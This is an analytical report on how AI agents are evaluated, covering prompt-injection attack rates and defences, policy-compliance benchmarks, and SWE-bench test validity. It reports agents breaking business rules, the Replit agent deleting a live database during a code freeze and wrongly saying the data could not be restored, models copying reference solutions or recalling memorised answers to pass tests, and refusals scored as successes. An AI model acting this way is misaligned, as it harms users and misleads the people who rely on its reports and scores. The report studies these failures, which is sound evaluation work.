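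The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on chat systems over 500 rounds by a program that adapted to earlier results. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A 200-round test would have measured an attack success rate of zero for these defences. Even if attackers don't learn, zero successes in 100 independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

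### Why rates from different tests are hard to compare

Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 48% of the time in AgentDojo, 56% in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which hid attacks in technical documents, and 92% in the published PIArena results that *Semantic Overlays* lists. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 31% of the time on PIArena and 1.0% in the 2026 competition. Both rates are correct, but a buyer who compared one model's PIArena rate with another's competition rate could easily choose the more vulnerable model.

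The wording of a fixed attack can affect its success more than the choice of model does. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings on GPT-4o, with success rates from 3.7% to 57.7%. A developer who had tested only the weakest would have thought the model nearly secure. Attackers who adapt to a defence do even better. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that adaptive attacks can get past defences against which the reported attack success rate was 0%.

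Adapting an attack can bring only a modest gain when the attacker has few attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing fixed attack worked in 2 of 80 scenarios and an adaptive one in 6 of 80, with at most 25 queries to the target. These numbers are too small to establish a difference by themselves. The paper also found that agents were less resistant to attacks from stronger models, so an attack success rate measured today may be too low once attackers have better models.

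Replaying old attacks can also change how the agents rank. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks from their competition on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the most vulnerable model in the live competition, but the replayed attacks succeeded less often against it (45%) than against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, at 2.5%.

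The replayed set overstates how well robust models resist attack, because most of its attacks were collected on weaker models. None of the attacks collected on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 collected on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

Researchers also count successes and attempts differently. In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* counted an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's task, which makes an agent that fails at the task look more secure.

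Most of these figures also describe models without the safeguards that a deployment can add. Dziemian and colleagues asked the model providers to switch off their filters. In AgentDojo, the tool filter brought GPT-4o's attack success rate below that of Claude 3 Opus without a safeguard, reversing their order. However, in 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the filter could not block it.

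*INFUSE* shows a similar effect. On a set of especially successful attacks, stricter instructions in the prompt lowered the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but also made some models less useful. With separate classifiers that screen text for unsafe content, the rate was about 44%. In the tests on chat systems, an output filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That test covered leaked text, so it does not show that an output filter would stop an agent from making a wrong payment.

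The choice of scenarios can change the average attack success rate as much as adding a safeguard can. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a competition in which every team used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b. In the organisers' baseline runs, the attack success rate was above 70% in seven scenarios and below 20% in nine, including three in which no attack worked. An evaluator could make the same agent look very weak or fairly strong by choosing different scenarios from the 21 in the competition.

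Developers have this freedom when they publish safety tests of their own models in technical reports or system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, combines in-house tests with outside ones, including Gray Swan's prompt-injection arena and a public bug bounty. Outside tests make selective reporting harder, particularly when several developers use the same ones with the same number of attempts.

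Results from Reflection's in-house suite show how much the choice of test can matter, though they concern harmful requests from users rather than injections. Beam refused 88.9% of these requests, the highest rate among the models compared, all of which have open weights. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused more of the requests about biological weapons (87.4% against 83.3%) and nuclear or radiological ones (91.5% against 87.8%). Beam also answered only 70.8% of the requests classed as sensitive but permissible. A security team with many such questions might prefer a model that ranks lower on refusals.

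The ranking of the models varies less across tests than their attack success rates do. Claude models had the lowest rates in both Gray Swan competitions, among the commercial models in the PIArena results, and in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, where Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 10.7% and three small open-weight models had rates above 83%. These results are useful for making a shortlist, but *When the Spec Sheet Lies* did not check whether the models' ordinary output was correct. The 10.7% is also an average across categories of attack. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was 5% or less in four categories, so most of the successful attacks came from the others, and a buyer who expects those other kinds of attack needs the separate rates.

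## Following business rules in customer-service and web tasks

Agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. Suppose a shop requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before refunding an order. The agent finds the order number in the customer's first message, skips the identity check and issues the refund. The database now shows the same refund as it would if the agent had checked. A grader that only compares the final database with the expected one, as τ-bench's mainly does, counts this as a success.

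*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. Only writing changes the database. Looking up a customer's identity is reading, and telling the customer about the refund policy is communicating, so a skipped check or an invented policy cannot be detected from the database's final state. A grader has to examine the record of the whole run to find such violations.

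### Completion under policy

An early measure of this kind comes from Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*. Completion under policy gives an agent credit for a task only if it finished the task and broke no rule:

completion under policy = (1/T) Σ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0].

Here T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the number of violations. The term in brackets is 1 if there were no violations and 0 otherwise.

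The benchmark has 375 tasks in three web applications: a code-hosting site, the back office of an online shop and a customer database. The tasks come with 3,057 rules in total. One rule requires the agent to ask before deleting a customer's record. Another requires it to keep new code repositories private even if the user wants them public.

Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% without violating a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Agent Workflow Memory came first on both measures (34% and 20%), followed by WorkArena Legacy (26% and 15%) and WebVoyager (12.8% and 10.3%). WebVoyager had the smallest share of completed tasks with a violation, but Levy and colleagues say this is because it rarely got far enough into a task for the rules to apply.

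These scores are generous because an agent got credit if any of three attempts succeeded. When all three had to succeed without a violation, the best agent completed only 5% of the tasks.

Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, although the number of rules had little effect on completion itself. Some decline is expected even if no single rule is hard to follow, because an agent that obeys each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, obeys all of ten rules only 60% of the time.

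The measure can reverse the order of two agents, as in this invented example:

| Out of 100 tasks | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 85 | 78 |
| Completed but broke a rule | 12 | 2 |
| Completed under policy | 73 | 76 |
| Not completed | 15 | 22 |

X completes seven more tasks than Y on an ordinary leaderboard, but three fewer if completions that violate policy are excluded. Whether a buyer should prefer Y depends on the cost of violations. If each uncompleted task costs F and each violation costs V, the buyer loses 15F + 12V with X and 22F + 2V with Y, assuming neither agent breaks rules on the tasks it fails to complete. Y is the better choice if V is more than 0.7F.

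Completion under policy gives no credit whether an agent fails a task or completes it by breaking a rule, so it treats the two outcomes as equally bad (V = F). This is too strict when the agent forgets a courtesy notice and far too lenient when it pays the wrong person. The score also doesn't reflect whether the agent broke rules in tasks it failed, so a buyer also needs the violation rate over all runs.

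### Successes through invalid steps

Cao and colleagues applied a similar filter to three models on τ-bench, running each task four times. A success also had to pass six checks: the agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions. GPT-5 judged the run records.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
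|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: all successes | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail: successes that passed every check | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline: all successes | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline: successes that passed every check | 44% | 30% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the setting. In retail, Mistral leads Kimi by 7 points before the checks and trails it by 11 afterwards. Grader error is unlikely to explain this reversal. Even if a tenth of the failed checks were false alarms for both models, Kimi would still lead by about nine points. GPT-5 comes first with or without the checks, so a buyer choosing among all three would have picked it in both cases.

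GPT-5 judged its own work as well as its competitors', which could have favoured it. The researchers reviewed all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. That review measures false alarms but not missed violations, so the judge may still have overlooked more of GPT-5's mistakes than of its competitors'.

Breaches of policy made up between 24% and 35% of each model's flagged errors in the airline tasks. Many of the others were false statements, such as a made-up flight detail or a nonexistent fee rule. These can harm customers too, but a firm that has a person approve every outgoing message would catch some of them.

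Two later benchmarks cover work with stricter procedures. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and insurance. In one task, a customer disputes a bank transaction by phone, and the bank also requires the complaint in writing. US rules then oblige the bank to tell the customer about this requirement and give the address. The agent leaves the same record whether or not it mentions this when filing the dispute. Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the required process.

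The proportion of invalid successes, about 80%, is much higher than in Levy and colleagues' results. This does not mean that agents have become less compliant, because Yu and colleagues fail a run for any missing disclosure, however minor, and their tasks come from fields with many such duties. They report that the models rank differently when grading includes the process, but so few runs pass both tests that a small change in the grading could alter the ranking again.

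*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases built from the records of real patient advocates, who help people obtain care from insurers and clinics. The agent must find out who pays for a new walker, for example, and get the patient's permission before sharing any records. A program, rather than a language model, checks each action for permission and evidence, and against a list of prohibitions. Of 921 runs that reached every required result, 254 (28%) broke a rule.

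Here the violations do affect which agent looks best. Claude Opus 5 reached the required results in 81.6% of its 141 runs and xAI's Grok 4.6 in 66.0%. But 41 of Opus 5's successes broke a rule, compared with 19 of Grok 4.6's, so each agent succeeded without a violation in 74 runs (52.5%). Grok 4.6 succeeded without a violation in all three runs of 38.3% of the cases, compared with 27.7% for Opus 5. It also cost less, at $2.25 per case compared with $5.46.

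By the earlier calculation, a buyer who considers a violation worse than an unfinished case should prefer Grok 4.6. If the violations are minor, Opus 5's extra completions may be worth its higher price. The results do not show which model is best under policy, because there are only 47 cases and the top model is not significantly better than the next five.

### Sixteen systems and four facets

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) provides a larger comparison with repeated runs. Its authors work at Salesforce, which sells software for customer relationship management (CRM), the records and processes a firm uses to deal with its customers. The benchmark has 555 tasks in nine fields, such as retail, payments, travel and customer support. A language model plays the customer, and every agent uses the same scaffold, so the sixteen systems differ only in the underlying model.

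The benchmark covers four facets:

- the outcome, meaning the final records and what the agent told the customer;
- the path, meaning whether it took the required actions with the right details and in the right order;
- operating viability, which consists of latency and cost;
- policy compliance, meaning that it tried nothing forbidden and left protected records unchanged.

In one payments task, the customer asks to move $1,000 out of an account that holds $180. After the bank's software rejects the transfer, the customer corrects the amount to $50. The agent must validate both amounts but transfer only the second, and the two balances must be right at the end. The agent fails the task if it tries to carry out the $1,000 transfer.

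The main score, strict success, requires an agent to pass every check that applies to a task. It covers the outcome, the path and compliance, while cost and latency appear separately. Six of the sixteen systems show how the facets differ:

| System | Rank and strict success, round 1 | Mean of three rounds | Customer support (of 125 tasks) | No forbidden act (of 165 tasks) | Strict success on the same 165 | Cost of round 1 |
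|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1st, 83.6% | 85.5% | 79 | 152 | 120 | $16.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2nd, 82.7% | 83.3% | 82 | 154 | 121 | $191.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3rd, 82.0% | 82.6% | 78 | 153 | 125 | $71.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8th, 80.7% | 80.1% | 75 | 151 | 115 | $4.77 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12th, 78.7% | 78.6% | 85 | 155 | 115 | no list price |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 14th, 65.6% | 67.3% | 54 | 157 | 98 | $8.60 |

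Checking the path and the records lowers the scores substantially but has little effect on their ranking. Banerjee and colleagues calculated how many tasks four systems would have passed if only the agent's replies counted, and every score rose by between 10.5 and 11.0 percentage points. Because the change was nearly the same for all four, it could change the order only of systems that were almost tied.

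The ranking changes most strikingly in customer support, where Muse Glimmer, 12th overall, came first with 85 of 125 tasks solved. Claude Opus 5 solved 82 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 79. These results come only from the first round, so the repeats do not directly show whether Muse Glimmer would keep its lead.

Muse Glimmer's results varied between rounds. Across all fields, it solved 78.6% of the tasks on average but only 67.9% in all three rounds. It must therefore have solved at least 89 of the 555 tasks in some rounds but not others. If these were spread evenly across the fields, about 20 would be in customer support, so a lead of three tasks could easily disappear in another run.

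Muse Glimmer also had the highest average model latency of the sixteen systems, at about 85 seconds. Part of this may be due to the machines it ran on, but a firm whose customers are waiting would have to investigate the delay before choosing Muse Glimmer because of its three-task lead.

The overall winner is better established. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in all three rounds, ahead of Claude Opus 5 by 0.9, 3.2 and 2.5 percentage points. Rank correlations between rounds range from 0.87 to 0.93, but lower positions are less stable. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from joint tenth in the first round to fifth in the third. Claude Sonnet 5's rise from joint fifth overall to second on the hardest tasks is smaller, so it may also be chance.

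Ranking the agents by policy compliance changes the order even more. The rank correlation between strict success and the number of tasks without a forbidden act is about 0.27. Nemotron Super rises from 14th to 1st and Muse Glimmer from 12th to 2nd, while Gemini 3.8 Flash falls from 1st to joint 8th. But Gemini 3.8 Flash had only five more tasks with a violation than Nemotron Super, and each count has a standard error of about three tasks, so even this difference could be due to chance. The compliance figures, too, come only from the first round.

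Only cost differs among the leading systems by more than the variation between runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost less than a tenth as much as Claude Opus 5 and solved more tasks in every round. GPT-5.6 Luna cost even less, but Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 16 more tasks in the first round for an additional $11.35. Gemini is therefore worth the extra money if a failed task costs more than about 71 cents. Both figures assume standard prices without discounts for repeated input.

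### How often and how badly agents break rules

A violation rate doesn't show how much harm the violations do. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin reported that the agent also told him the data could not be restored, but he later recovered them.

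In a count of violations, deleting the database would weigh as much as leaving out a notice. To tell them apart, a buyer can estimate a loss for each kind of violation:

expected loss per task = v₁L₁ + v₂L₂ + …,

where vⱼ is the average number of violations of kind j per task and Lⱼ is the loss from each one.

Suppose all 12 of Agent X's violations in the earlier example were missing notices that cost $5 each to fix, or $60 in total, while one of Agent Y's two violations was a deletion that cost $20,000. X would be far safer to choose, even though Y completed more tasks under policy.

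Y made one deletion in 100 tasks, so its true deletion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. Even at the lowest of these rates, Y's expected loss would be about $500 per 100 tasks, well above X's $60.

A deletion that happens once in 1,000 tasks would probably not show up in a 100-task test, so a buyer also has to ask what the agent could do with the access it has.

Limiting that access can be more effective than choosing a different agent. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. In CXBench's default setup, the agent can likewise only draft a request, and the surrounding software submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. The agent therefore cannot submit an unconfirmed request, but it can still leave out a required disclosure.

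Most of the measures in this section do not account for how serious a violation is. Completion under policy, Cao and colleagues' checks and CXBench all reject a run for any violation they detect. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk as a next step. The Princeton reliability study scored severity, but not well enough for a buyer to estimate losses from the scores.

### Unstated rules, faulty graders and excessive caution

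All of these measures depend on written rules. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect breaches of the unwritten norms that experienced staff follow. In CRM-Agent-Bench, only 165 of the 555 tasks explicitly prohibit anything. On the other 390, an agent that does the task but also does something harmful loses credit only if the harmful action makes another check fail.

Agents may also break rules because nobody has told them the procedure. In BABA-Bench, the case file that the agent sees does not list the permission rules, and most permission failures concern the patient's consent. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified sequence of steps, the share of runs that reached every result without a violation rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. The second model's lead shrank from 14 points to 6. For a firm that can write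 out its procedures in the same detail, the choice of model may matter less than the benchmark suggests.

Grading errors also arise in interpreting rules and records. Some of the false alarms that Cao and colleagues found came from harmless differences in wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable". For CXBench, Yu and colleagues interpreted the regulations and had software-engineering experts review how each one became a check. Because their interpretation could be wrong, they do not treat a failed check as proof that an agent broke the law.

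A more serious error occurred in a payments task in CRM-Agent-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a $15.50 purchase correctly, but when the customer asked for more details, it claimed it had made up its earlier report and ran the whole purchase again. The language-model judge found no contradiction in the agent's statements, and the run also passed the checks on actions and their order. The mistake showed only in the final records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155, so evaluations need to check the end state as well as the agent's steps.

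Errors like these change the ranking only if they affect some agents more than others. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of the valid successes of both Agent X and Agent Y, their scores fall from 73 and 76 to about 69 and 72. If it wrongly rejects 2% of X's and 7% of Y's, perhaps because Y words its replies unusually, X leads 71.5 to 70.7. A three-point lead under policy is convincing only if the grader's error rate is known for each agent.

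An agent can also avoid violations by doing very little. Nemotron Super had the best compliance in CRM-Agent-Bench, committing no forbidden act on 157 of the 165 tasks, but it fully succeeded on only 98. It also made the fewest tool calls per task of the sixteen systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed a forbidden act on four more tasks than Nemotron Super but fully succeeded on 27 more. Across all the systems, nearly three quarters of failures involved no forbidden act, and the agent had usually left out something it was supposed to do.

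Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it recognised the rule, because it failed to act at all, or because the scaffold never offered it the tool. Their scaffold shows the model only the tools for one part of the work at a time, so some of the measured compliance may be due to the scaffold. A buyer who gives the same model every tool at once could see more violations.

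Refusing too much lowers an agent's completion under policy, because a refused task counts as not completed. This penalty disappears if the grader wrongly counts inaction as success. *R2A-Sales* (2026), a benchmark for sales agents, describes a run in which the small model Qwen3-8B repeated the customer's refusal word for word and took no final action. The basic scoring rule recorded this as a safe success.

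## Code that passes SWE-bench tests and is rejected by maintainers

Many of the standards for new code in software projects are unwritten, unlike the rules that the customer-service benchmarks test. To change an open-source project, someone submits a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the developers responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main code. SWE-bench Verified uses tests in place of the maintainer's decision.

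Each task comes from a pull request that a project merged. Two sets of tests grade the agent's patch (its change to the code), as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the patch fixes the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass unless the patch has broken something. The agent can't see any of these tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

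SWE-bench's check for broken code is incomplete because it runs only the test files that the human fix modified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on patches from three tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed were wrong, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points.

A maintainer also considers whether the patch solves the problem in untested cases, whether it harms other parts of the program and whether it meets the project's standards. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example of a patch that falls short only on standards. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, the model used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is correct, so a test of the program's behaviour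 would pass. But if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will be saved.

### What four maintainers accepted

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review patches that SWE-bench had already graded. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

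The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing who or what had written each one. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks because the code was an old version. METR told them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, which favoured the agents. In the main analysis, any patch that failed the SWE-bench tests counted as rejected.

Reviewers can disagree even about good code, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Many of the rejections were probably due to taste or circumstance, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

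METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68.

A model whose patches maintainers accept on 34% of the tasks therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and produced an acceptable patch on about 23%, or 34% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after allowing for noise, but these averages put the share closer to 40%.

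The baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of the interval and about 30 at the high end. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches that their projects had merged years ago, which would have raised the baseline and widened the gap.

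For each rejection, the maintainers recorded whether the patch failed to solve the issue, broke other code or was of poor quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. The kinds of failure changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. A developer can often tidy up such a patch, whereas one that doesn't solve the issue may save no work.

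The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so pytest's larger gap may be due to stricter project standards or just a stricter reviewer.

### Whether the order of the models changed

METR also estimated each model's time horizon under both standards. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human developer needs, at which the model succeeds half the time.

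| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first either way, while GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. The exact horizons are unreliable, and a difference between 2 and 4 minutes means little, because SWE-bench gives only broad ranges for how long its tasks take and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

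METR's average gaps are better evidence about GPT-5. The gap is 24.2 points for all five models but 20.6 for the four from Anthropic, which implies a gap of about 39 points for GPT-5. Judging by METR's standard errors, the 18-point difference between GPT-5 and the Anthropic models is more than twice its standard error, so maintainer review probably lowers GPT-5's score more than the others'. METR also found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

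GPT-5 was about 10 points above the average of the four Anthropic models when judged by the tests, and about 8 points below it when judged by the maintainers. That 8-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error, so it is less certain that GPT-5 was the worse model overall.

A buyer who chose the model with the highest test score would therefore also have chosen the maintainers' favourite. The tests were much less help in choosing between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which were only one patch apart. For a team that cares about code quality, the maintainers' reviews are a reason to choose Opus 4, but not a conclusive one.

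Five models are too few to show how often better grading changes the ranking. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers the top thirty agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. It used language models to write additional tests, some of them designed to catch wrong patches that the models had invented and the original tests had accepted. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%.

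The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The previous runner-up fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead. The old leader went from 7 tasks ahead of this agent to 16 behind it. When Liu and colleagues compared leaderboard entries with the top one, a deficit of 18 tasks was statistically significant but one of 14 was not. The 16-task deficit falls between the two, so this reversal is a borderline case. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt that added fewer tests and corrected the program that reads the test results, changed 11 of 45 ranks on SWE-bench Verified.

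### Older models and a single attempt

The newest of the five models METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and all five ran with the same scaffold, which Epoch AI has since upgraded. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

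Agents' pull requests often do better in practice. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) collected 33,596 of them from GitHub and found that the share projects merged ranged from 43% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. People had chosen the tasks and could ask for changes, and many of the pull requests were for easy work. Projects merged 84% of changes to documentation, for example, compared with 64% of bug fixes. The agents worked on different tasks for different projects, so their merge rates do not show which agent is better.

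METR's *Notes*, where the maintainer study appeared, lists no follow-up with newer models. The closest comparison is Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark by the company Snorkel. It reports a basic solve rate, based only on tests of the program's behaviour, and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also requires concise code that follows the project's practices. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives results from July 2026 for 95 tasks.

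Claude Opus 5 had the highest basic rate, at 62.1% (59 tasks). Its tasteful rate was 34.7% (33 tasks), so 44% of its passing solutions failed on quality. That share is close to METR's adjusted figure, though the tasks and reviewers were different. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 33 tasks tastefully, tying with Opus 5 for first place.

A buyer who looked only at the basic rate would choose Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol does equally well when quality is included. It costs $0.99 per task in output tokens, compared with $1.80 for Opus 5 and $2.98 for Fable 5. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, while 55 were solved by at least one, so the choice could still depend on the kind of work a team does.

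Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the quality of the code. Ehrenberg reports that their judgements agree well with those of human experts, but the results are not a replication of METR's study.

FrontierCode, the source of the warning example, comes closer to a maintainer's judgement. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the criteria for its 150 tasks, and a patch scores zero if it fails any requirement they would insist on before merging. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 came first, scoring 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on those 50 but used as little as a quarter of the tokens.

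Cognition, which created FrontierCode, also sells a coding agent called Devin. It has already replaced the benchmark twice. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that version 1.1 gives a zero to runs that looked up solutions online, and that Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0. Lu and colleagues do not report how many of the same patches would have passed on tests alone, so their results cannot show whether METR's gap has narrowed.

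### Correct code that fails the tests

Tests can also reject good code. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, in most cases because the tests demanded something that the description did not:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asks for a program that draws diagrams of code to read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.
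- In 18.8%, the tests covered additional behaviour. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI reviewed only tasks that its model often failed, so these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. They correspond to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500.

OpenAI's findings look so different from METR's because the two selected different cases. OpenAI started from failures, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up, while METR started mainly from patches that had passed, where the likely error is an overly lenient test. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed, and they found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of 27 issues. That sample was small and not random, and a maintainer might reject a working patch because of its style,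 which OpenAI's reviewers were not judging.

Faulty tests can also reward a model for remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions word for word. The company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

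OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July 2026, after auditing the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

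This audit found many tests that were too strict, but the engineers also judged that in 9.4% of all tasks the main problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Of these 480 tasks, 141 had tests that required something the instructions never stated, and 34 had tests that did not check part of the change. In one of the 34, a function meant to read from a cache could pass even if it always reported finding nothing. For 223 of the 480, the only specific change was to the grading files, such as a script that had been running more tests than it needed, so not all 480 tasks were broken.

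The team also closed off ways to pass without solving the task. One frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed, and it passed only 237 of these after the team blocked GitHub. The original grader would have given full marks to an agent that left the code unchanged and replaced Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5 93.2%. On a set of 51 hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 88.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 58.8%. These two models ran with different scaffolds, which may explain part of the reversal. Dan and colleagues still grade the code only by running tests, so none of these scores show whether a maintainer would accept it.

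### Why a single correction factor does not work

Because both kinds of error occur, the share of an agent's work that a team can use depends on more than its score:

usable share = S(1 − a) + (1 − S)b.

Here S is the test score, a is the share of passing patches that are not good enough, and b is the share of failing patches that are good enough.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes the tests on 60. If 24 of those patches are unusable and 12 of the 40 failing ones are fine, the team can use 48, so the score is 12 points too high. If someone repairs only the tests that are too strict, the score rises to 72 while the usable work stays at 48, so the score is 24 points too high. Repairing only the tests that are too lenient would lower the score to 36, which is 12 points too low. Improving the tests can therefore make the score a worse estimate of usable work if it corrects only one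 kind of error.

Adding tests to catch wrong patches can also cause valid ones to be rejected. In an example from *SWE-ABS*, 25 patches to the web framework Django passed the original tests but failed when a database password was a number instead of text. Yu, Cao and colleagues consider these patches wrong, but their summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so an auditor applying OpenAI's standard might consider the new test too strict.

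The ratio in METR's study differs too much between models for a buyer to correct every test score by multiplying it by the average, which is about 0.58 after adjustment. The ratio is about 0.6 for the four Anthropic models together and about 0.4 for GPT-5, so using 0.58 for all of them would overstate GPT-5's usable work by nearly half. Multiplying every score by the same number would also leave the models in the same order.

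The rate of wrongly rejected patches can also differ between models. When a test requires a function name that the description omits, an equally good solution that uses another name fails, which favors models that have memorized the original fix.

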